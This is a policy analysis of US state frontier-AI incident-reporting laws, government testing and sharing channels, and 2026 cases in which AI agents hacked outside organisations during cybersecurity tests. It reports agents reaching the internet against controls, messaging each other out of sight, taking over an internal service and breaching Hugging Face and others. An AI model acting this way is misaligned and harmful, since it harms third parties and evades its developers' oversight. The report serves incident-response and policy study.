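The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois' SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws follow the same template.

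The laws apply to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
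- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

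| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | The same | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | The same |
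| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt, including copies sent to other agencies | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Possible onward sharing | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, including the Attorney General | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
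| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer would not have to report the earlier hospital attack to any of these states, even if a patient died. Nobody touched the model's weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, people directed the attack, and the harm was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The states' 24-hour rule would not apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. In the EU, by contrast, the developer would have ten days to report the death.

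Another gap is that a developer whose weights are stolen need not tell the states unless the theft causes death or injury, or leads to another kind of critical safety incident. The deception trigger is the only one of the four that requires no harm, so it is the closest to a rule for reporting near misses.

The deadlines also start at different times. Suppose staff find strong evidence on 1 March that a model deceived them to escape monitoring, and they confirm it on 8 March. The Illinois report is due on 4 March. In New York the safest date is also 4 March, although a company might argue that the period starts only when it determines that an incident occurred, which would give it until 11 March. In California the deadline is 16 March if the company "discovered" the incident when it found the evidence, or 23 March if discovery required confirmation.

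A company can usually prepare a first report to these states in three days, because it needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) warning against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis therefore applies less to these first reports. The bigger weakness is that the company may amend the report when it learns more but does not have to, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires regular updates and an analysis of the cause. New York may narrow this gap, because its new office can make rules requiring more information after an incident, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

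Other developers would learn little from these reports. The laws do not require an attacker's network addresses or the text of a jailbreak, and they name only public bodies as recipients. Each state will also publish an annual summary of anonymous, combined information or send one to its legislature, though anonymity will be hard to preserve in a state that has had only one incident. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029.

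Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must separately send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Officials may learn more from these summaries, which can cover models that the public has not yet seen. California lets the developer choose a different schedule, but New York and Illinois must agree to it. Only New York's law expressly allows the receiving office to pass the summaries to other government bodies.

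The fines in the table, like the summaries, apply only to these large developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models must also report critical safety incidents. All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of their own. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

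### Testing agreements with the US and UK institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute both test frontier models, but neither is a regulator. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release and provided for joint research on risks and safeguards.

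Companies may tell the institutes far more than the state laws require. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent could access. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also gave the UK institute non-public details of its safeguards against biological misuse, and the institute responded with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

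Findings about one company's model can reach its rivals through publication. In April 2026 the UK institute published its evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that a version of the model had completed a complex simulated attack that the institute designed. Any developer could read the results and test its own model for similar abilities.

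Publication is less suitable for an unfixed flaw. When CAISI announced its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it planned to give each company feedback about its own models. It did not announce a way to warn one company about a weakness in the other's model.

An institute with access to several companies' models could still warn them about a jailbreak without revealing any company's confidential information. If it discovers the jailbreak while testing one model, it can try the same prompt on the others and tell each company only how its own model responded, so no company would learn whose model was tested first. This is harder when a company supplied the jailbreak, because the institute might need that company's permission to reuse it.

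Governments are also setting up channels with each other. Axios reported that in September 2026, after President Trump's summit with President Xi, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It may not cover jailbreaks or misuse indicators.

### The planned AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Companies in one industry use ISACs to share information about security threats, and ISACs already exist for sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would lead the new centre. The plan also gave roles to CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

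According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), the AI-ISAC would let companies and agencies share threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports about AI systems. It would also alert its members to AI-related cyber threats and reach a wider audience than the FMF's exchange. In the hospital case, FMF members could search for the attackers' accounts, but other hospitals could learn which network addresses to block only through a channel that includes healthcare.

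In February 2026 the AI cybersecurity sharing centre was still in development. An official at CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, said the government did not want to create something too similar to what companies might already have. OODA Loop's *AI cybersecurity sharing hub under review as policy talks continue* reported that the centre had no official launch timeline.

In March 2025, DHS dismantled the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum where government and industry discussed threats, according to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026). Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that DHS had set up a successor called ANCHOR-CI by July 2026.

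The old council had legal protections that let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory risk. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the filing that established ANCHOR-CI omits them. The AI-ISAC's designers must also choose whether to include such protections. Companies could join a centre without them, but their lawyers might advise them to say little in meetings.

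### What the FMF's director asked of government

In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole said he would not advocate specific policies, but he named priorities for information sharing. The first was to strengthen existing channels, because he said building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. This advice is in some tension with the plan to create an AI-ISAC. It also favours an organisation that already runs one of these channels, though that does not make it wrong.

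He also wanted clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Export controls can apply when a US company sends certain technology abroad or gives it to a foreign citizen working in the United States. A developer that sends a detailed attack method to a rival's security team may therefore need to know where the team's members work and what citizenship they hold.

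Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency for its records, including information a developer has shared with it, but the agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court did not decide whether information is confidential without such a promise, so a developer has good reason to ask for one in writing before sharing anything.

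### Who decides what officials learn

Legislators in California and New York concluded that voluntary disclosure is not enough. The California Legislature found that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information, and said that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. New York's law contains a similar finding.

Concern about selective reporting is reasonable because companies can leave out incidents without lying. A developer has an incentive to tell officials about a foreign group that attacked its model, since the government may help stop the group. It has less incentive to report that its own staff ignored an alert. Officials who hear only about outside attacks could conclude that outsiders are the main danger.

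Meserole used public test scores to illustrate the trend officials had missed. In early 2025, researchers predicted that scores on a demanding software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93% for its Mythos model. Officials could have followed this trend without private briefings, but they depend on the companies to tell them that a particular safeguard has failed or that an unreleased model has a dangerous new ability.

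The state laws only partly correct this because the incidents they cover are limited to very severe ones. Companies must tell officials about catastrophes and certain risk assessments, but they can still choose whether to report most jailbreaks, misuse cases and near misses.

Authorities can also learn about threats from developers' employees. California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law does not protect outside organisations that evaluate models. These evaluators may know about a problem but fear losing access if they report it.

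### How secrecy and penalties affect candour

All three state laws exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, because a company will write a more detailed report if competitors, journalists and attackers cannot obtain it. In California, the reports may go to legislators and the governor, but officials may first remove what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will not be able to check whether officials acted on a particular warning.

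The exemption may discourage companies from reporting less serious events because it covers only reports of critical safety incidents. The hospital attack is not one, so if the developer told California about it, the developer would have to rely on the general exceptions in the state's public-records law to keep its report confidential. A legislature that wants early warnings could extend the exemption to near misses and misuse cases that companies report voluntarily.

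Reporting an incident can also expose a large developer to penalties. An incident is not in itself a violation of the state laws, but the developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published safety framework. If the framework promises continuous monitoring and an incident report reveals that the monitoring was off for a week, the report gives the Attorney General evidence for a fine.

Illinois links reporting and enforcement most closely, because reports go straight to the Attorney General, the only official who can seek penalties in court. In New York, a separate office receives reports and must consider forwarding them to the Attorney General. California's emergency services office may also forward the reports it receives. The EU places both reporting and enforcement within the European Commission.

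Developers would probably report more to a separate recipient that could not forward their reports for enforcement. Even a moderate change in each company's willingness to report can make a large difference to what officials see. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose four developers each have a near miss because of the same weakness, and officials notice the pattern if at least two report it. If each developer has an independent 20% chance of reporting, officials notice the pattern 18% of the time. If a separate recipient raised that chance to 60%, they would notice it 82% of the time.

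The drawback is that the enforcer might never learn about a company that repeatedly breaks its promises. One solution is to extend the narrow safe harbour suggested earlier for lawsuits, so that the Attorney General would have to prove the violation from the company's own logs and not from the report. Failing to report and lying in a report would remain punishable. The 2015 cyber-sharing law contains a related protection. While it is in force, governments generally may not use threat indicators a company shares under it to regulate that company's lawful activities.

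CAISI and the UK institute already work without the power to fine companies, and companies have given them access to unreleased models and details of safeguards. This fits the case for separation but is not strong evidence for it, because the companies also get expert testing in return.

A separate recipient for reports would probably matter less in the three states than in the EU. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover. In the states, fear of lawsuits and bad publicity is likely to affect what companies write more than fear of fines, and a separate recipient would not stop an injured person from suing.

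## How news of the 2026 agent incidents travelled

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside organisations' systems without permission. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. Most of the incidents happened while the developers or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and each held evidence that could have helped the others, so the incidents are a test of how well such information travels.

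### Who learned what, and when

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and took credentials, private code and some data.
- Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations, in one case after publishing a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines.
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked one organisation, which Meta did not name.
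- Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies.
- OpenAI's agents reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
- OpenAI models also got online during a test that was meant to be offline, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

In the table, a dash marks a date that remains unconfirmed. Irregular is an outside company that tests models for several developers.

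| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim told | Other developers told privately | Authorities told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though it had already detected the attack | – | Police by 16 July, by Hugging Face; European Commission before OpenAI's public statement | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July for two, third not reached by 30 July | Late July, by Irregular | European Commission before the public | 30 July |
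| Meta, one organisation | – | Probably late July | – | – | – | 5 August |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | Yes, date – | – | US federal authorities, date – | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | – | 10 September, Australian government | – |
| OpenAI, test by Irregular | – | Probably late July | – | – | – | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, UK institute's tests | – | – | – | – | The institute is a government body | 4 August |

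### Two investigations of one attack

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model had powered the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considered two possibilities, a jailbroken commercial model or one that anyone can download. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research network started a separate investigation. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials the next day among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own breach. It also recognised the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server from its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental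 attack*, draws on an OpenAI conference talk and describes this contact as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

The two companies had in effect matched misuse indicators. The credentials alone were weak evidence, because two unrelated attackers could have stolen the same ones, but the server name and the storage account made a coincidence very unlikely.

OpenAI and Hugging Face might have made the connection sooner. Hugging Face's public post named no servers or accounts for other companies to search for. If Hugging Face already had the OpenAI server name on 17 July, a short exchange of indicators that day could have alerted OpenAI before its agents took over one of its own research clusters on 19 July. But Hugging Face had no particular reason to suspect a customer asking about its data.

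Hugging Face also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. The providers, which Hugging Face did not name, had received evidence from the attack and treated it as possible misuse. A contact point for victims could have sent that evidence to the providers' security teams. Because Hugging Face was outside the FMF, it could not use the members' exchange to ask six developers at once whether they recognised the traces.

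### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but it had missed earlier chances to find the problem. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, an alert led staff to more of this activity, and the on-call team advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the response leaders did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

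Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI failed to detect some of them, but it observed one in late May and failed to share the information internally. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, 46 days before the main attack began. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack, but investigating it could have given Hugging Face an early warning.

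OpenAI shared one piece of information quickly. On 6 July, a day after responders found the takeover, it told the software company JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's product that the agents had used. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting flaws to vendors, but the agents' strange behaviour fitted no such routine. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident.

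OpenAI has since planned a protocol to rank signs of misbehaviour by severity, set out when staff must escalate them, and clarify who decides on measures such as notifying affected parties. The published outline does not include warnings to other AI developers. Adding them would be a small change, since OpenAI will already have to decide whom to notify.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack, but not the warnings in May, June and early July or the later contacts with Hugging Face. The account of who knew what before and after the attack therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

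### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and had identified all three incidents by the second. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

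This is strong evidence that one developer's disclosure helped another find harm. Anthropic says it searched because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the victims had not complained. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might have found the incidents much later or not at all.

OpenAI's disclosure mattered partly because Anthropic then knew to look for models that had got online from a supposedly closed test, which made its search much more efficient. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the incidents. If Anthropic had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. It would have needed to read more than 15,000 for an even chance.

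A general description of the Hugging Face attack was enough. Lists of stolen credentials or server names would not have helped Anthropic, because its incidents had different victims and a different cause. OpenAI could have sent the same description privately to other developers on 20 July, but they would have learned of the attack only a day earlier. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's mentions a private warning through the FMF or any other channel.

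OpenAI also kept searching, and on 28 July it reported that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more in other evaluations (OpenAI, 2026). It said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. A week later, it disclosed two further incidents in tests by outside evaluators.

One of those evaluators was the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models from both companies acted against real people and organisations, and that the institute changed its testing rules. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that the attempts failed and no model escaped its test environment. The institute's statement followed OpenAI's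 first disclosure by two weeks, but the timing alone does not show that the disclosure prompted the institute to investigate.

### The tester the companies shared

The other evaluator was Irregular, which Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes as a start-up that leading AI labs trusted to evaluate their frontier models. All three of Anthropic's incidents involved Irregular's test environments, as did those at Meta and Google, which explains why so many similar cases came to light within weeks.

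Irregular had built a test around a fictional company whose name matched a real internet domain, and had unintentionally left internet access available. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says this one scenario affected several of its customers. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* reports that Irregular told Reuters Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

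Irregular warned other developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and an Irregular spokesperson later said that "relevant labs were notified in late July" (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). If Anthropic's notice was how Irregular first learned of the problem, the warning reached the other labs within about four days. Irregular has not explained what it meant by "relevant". It may have told every customer that used the scenario, or only those whose models had attacked someone.

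News of the incidents went from OpenAI's public statement to Anthropic, then to Irregular, and then to Google and probably Meta. Irregular was important because it could check the same scenario across several developers, while each developer could check only its own tests.

It had not used this advantage before July. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its logs were also full of attacks the models were supposed to carry out, so an ordinary hacking alarm would have gone off constantly. An alarm for contact with unapproved outside addresses would have been more useful, although it would still produce many false alarms in tests that allow wide internet access.

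Earlier detection might have prevented some of the breaches. Anthropic's incidents began in April and Google's happened in May. If the April incident came from the shared scenario, and Anthropic or Irregular had noticed it at once, Irregular could have withdrawn the scenario before Google's tests.

Irregular was more guarded in public. According to the headline of a 7 August article, *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026), it would not disclose whether the problem had affected other developers. By then both Irregular and Google knew about the Gemini breaches. Irregular says it waited for its customers' statements before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes.

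Contracts could require a tester to tell every customer within a day of a test scenario reaching a real system. The notice would describe the fault without identifying the developer or model involved, since developers would be reluctant to give unreleased models to a tester that named its customers. It would carry little risk under competition law because it would contain no commercial plans.

Irregular, the tester, could also give victims a fuller account by combining the developers' notices, if its customers agreed. Models from several developers targeted the domain that matched the fictional company's name, so the domain's owner could receive a separate notice from each developer, none of which would describe all the intrusions. Irregular has called for clearer ways to share information across organisations, and wants the rules for sharing evidence such as test transcripts settled in advance.

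The FMF's agreement may not cover this kind of problem. A model that attacks real systems by itself could count as a capability of concern, but a contractor's faulty test setup is harder to place in the agreement's published categories. Irregular is not an FMF member, so one of the affected developers would have had to send the warning.

### Slow detection and slow disclosure

The dates show separately how long a developer took to learn of an incident and how long it then took to tell others. The ranges below allow for dates given only as a month and treat "late July" as 27–31 July.

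| Case | From the event to the developer's knowledge | From knowledge to telling the victim | From knowledge to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the attack | Same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | 85–114 days | 3 days, if this was one of the two victims it reached | 6 days |
| Google | 57–91 days | – | 49–53 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | – |

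Anthropic's delay arose almost entirely because it had not detected the incidents. A faster channel to other developers would not have helped while Anthropic had nothing to report, but a warning from someone else could have helped, as OpenAI's disclosure did.

The Medicare case involved both kinds of delay. The Australian government learned of the event 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least 10 of those days. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what the agents had done. But a government can secure its own system while the developer is still investigating, so the developer need not finish before sending a first notice.

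Google also took a long time to learn of its incidents, and then chose not to make them public. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google told the three companies and federal authorities but saw no need for a public statement because the model had done no damage. Google confirmed the incidents only after questions from The Wall Street Journal. It compared them to a bug bounty exercise. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite researchers to find and report weaknesses in their systems, and these three had not.

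Google's silence probably did little harm to other developers' defences, because Irregular had already notified the affected labs and Anthropic had published a detailed account on 30 July. The silence mattered more for public oversight. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter questioning its containment, monitoring and decisions to reduce safeguards during tests. Google had a similar incident at that time, but the public did not learn of it for another six weeks.

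Outsiders uncovered some of OpenAI's other incidents. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems activity, for example, although Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that OpenAI itself revealed that its agents had hacked RubyGems in May. If the researchers found the activity first, this is another case in which the first public warning did not come from a developer's own monitoring.

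### Which incidents companies had to report

Few of these incidents clearly triggered a legal duty to report. The assessments in the table are interpretations, based on the EU's definition of a serious incident and California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's and Illinois' laws were not yet in effect.

| Case | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Arguable, and OpenAI filed a report | Doubtful, unless the agents deceived OpenAI |
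| Anthropic | Unclear, depends on the harm to the three organisations | Probably not |
| Meta | Unclear, because the extent of the harm is not public | Probably not |
| Google | Probably not, if the model did no damage | Probably not |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Doubtful without serious harm to people, property or infrastructure | Probably not |

Of the incidents, the Hugging Face attack is the one with the strongest case for a report under EU law. The agents took credentials and code, and Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines. It is debatable whether this amounts to serious harm to property, and the AI Act does not list a cybersecurity breach as a harm in itself.

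The Act's exemption for testing before release adds another difficulty. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, which supports applying the exemption. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells access to a version of that model with stronger safeguards. The Commission could argue that a model already on the market does not become exempt when its developer tests it again.

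In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic has not said what the rows contained. If they held personal data, the incident might involve a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Medicare portal incident would be harder to classify as such a breach, even if the agents had seen patients' records, because EU law does not normally govern an Australian agency's handling of Australian patients' data.

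None of the published accounts describes a death or injury, so California's rule on loss of control does not apply. Deception is the more likely ground for a report there because it requires no harm. OpenAI's agents communicated through unapproved channels and got around its network controls, but breaking those rules is not in itself deception. If investigators found that the agents had deliberately hidden their activity, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the law did not apply. The exception for tests that provoke deception might not protect the company, because the evaluation tested hacking.

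Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of an exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. Deception is therefore an unlikely ground for reporting Anthropic's incidents in California.

Even a clear duty to report would not have produced early reports of incidents that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's reporting deadlines would have started running in late July, when it learned of an April intrusion. The breached organisations may have had their own reporting duties under data protection law, but two of them did not know about the breaches until Anthropic contacted them.

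## Models from other industries and proposals for AI

News of the 2026 agent incidents reached other developers largely through OpenAI's public statement and a contractor that several of them happened to share. Other industries have permanent channels for such warnings, and three of those channels publish figures on their work. Researchers have also designed new channels for AI, which differ mainly in who may send a warning and who receives it.

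### Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016 the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service for exchanging technical traces of cyberattacks, such as malicious network addresses. Participants' software sends and receives these traces automatically. Federal agencies have their own collection of traces, and companies and others outside the federal government can use a public collection after signing its terms.

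The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviews the service every two years. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
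| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in CISA's threat-sharing service fell by 65% in four years, and the inspector general blames weak recruitment. CISA paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. At least one major organisation discovered the service only through its own research. But the number of participants had already halved in 2021, so the pause cannot explain most of the decline.

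The volume of indicators depends on a few large contributors. In 2022, a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about transferring its data. In 2024, volume rose almost tenfold, mainly because one cybersecurity platform had joined. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one.

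Other agencies gained much less than the tenfold rise suggests. The Energy Department received about 50% more records through AIS in 2024 than in 2023, and the Justice Department received fewer, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by seven inspectors general. The Commerce Department complained that many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. The Treasury's security team received some information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

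DHS OIG (2022) had already found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing. CISA has since acknowledged that users value context and precision over volume and speed alone. It now scores each indicator so that recipients can filter out low-scoring ones.

There is little evidence that Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) prevents attacks. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organisations. Those it interviewed found AIS useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

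AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which over a year is four times the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) operating revenue in 2025. At that rate, each record cost about $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024. The drop came almost entirely from one new contributor, and a lower cost per record is of little value if nobody can use the records.

AI developers could use a similar service for attackers' network addresses, but automatic delivery would be a poor way to share jailbreaks because it would send working attacks to many organisations that have no model to protect. An exchange with only six main contributors could depend heavily on one of them, so the FMF should track how much each member supplies.

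The decline occurred even though the 2015 cyber-sharing law, with its antitrust exemption, was in force throughout these years. The Justice Department still found companies worried about antitrust and about the consequences of cooperating with law enforcement. A similar law for AI might remove some companies' objections, but it would not give them a reason to contribute.

### The terrorism hash database

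The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit through which technology companies cooperate against terrorist content. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to a shared database. Other members compare that hash with hashes of files on their own services, so nobody has to send the video itself. By 2024 the database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024*.

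An ordinary file hash matches only an exact copy, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Perceptual hashes also match near copies, since similar pictures produce similar hashes. Neither type can distinguish a recruiter's post from a news report that uses the same footage, so a company still has to decide whether its rules allow the post.

Critics object that outsiders cannot check what the database contains. Nobody can tell from a hash alone whether the original was an execution video or a lawful political speech, and a wrong entry could lead several platforms to remove the same lawful material. GIFCT has an independent advisory committee, but member companies sit on its operating board.

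GIFCT has accepted that its hash-sharing database needs improvement. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes work with START, a terrorism research consortium, that produced recommendations on transparency and accuracy. GIFCT planned to implement them during 2025.

An outside auditor could check such a database without publishing it. Suppose the auditor examines the originals behind 300 randomly chosen hashes and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all entries were wrong, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true error rate is probably below 1%. The FMF could let an auditor sample its jailbreak repositories in the same way.

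Sharing hashes would help AI developers recognise known malware or a poisoned document in training data. Hashes work badly for prompts, because attackers can reword a prompt and even an exact match may come from an innocent user. The developer receiving the information has to look at what else the user's account did, and the developer sharing it has to explain why it considered the prompt malicious.

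GIFCT's emergency procedure fits AI better than its database does. After an attack with a significant online element, GIFCT activates the procedure so members can share information about related material on their services. GIFCT activated it seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Anthropic was one of seven companies that joined GIFCT in 2025.

The FMF could run a similar procedure for AI incidents. Its staff would describe the problem, ask every member to search for it, and set a deadline for replies. After the Hugging Face attack, a short description was enough for Anthropic to find three incidents of its own. Under this procedure, the other members would have received the same description and a request to act on it.

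### Lantern and the duty to investigate

People who sexually exploit children may meet a child on one service, exchange images on another and send money through a third. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern in 2023 so that the companies running such services could connect their evidence. By the end of 2025, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had joined.

Participants in Lantern share "signals", pieces of information that may help another company find abuse on its own service. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals for that year.

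| Type of signal | Number in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 38% |
| Keywords and generative AI prompts | 32,729 | 3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 1% |

A company that receives a signal must investigate its own service before it acts. In one case, Meta found people trading abuse material and shared what it knew through Lantern. Block, a payments company, then identified 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service, closed them and reported the activity to the authorities. Block would have struggled to connect the payments to abuse without Meta's explanation. Microsoft also acted against several Xbox accounts.

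This rule would suit AI developers for the competition law and fairness reasons discussed earlier, and because prompts need more interpretation than files do. But it takes staff time. A record of suspicious prompts would usually require more human work than most of Lantern's signals, 96% of which are web addresses and hashes that software can match before a person looks at them.

Lantern also publishes what companies did with the signals. Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives the 2024 figures, and the 2023 figures are the programme's published totals minus those for the other two years.

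| Enforcement actions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |

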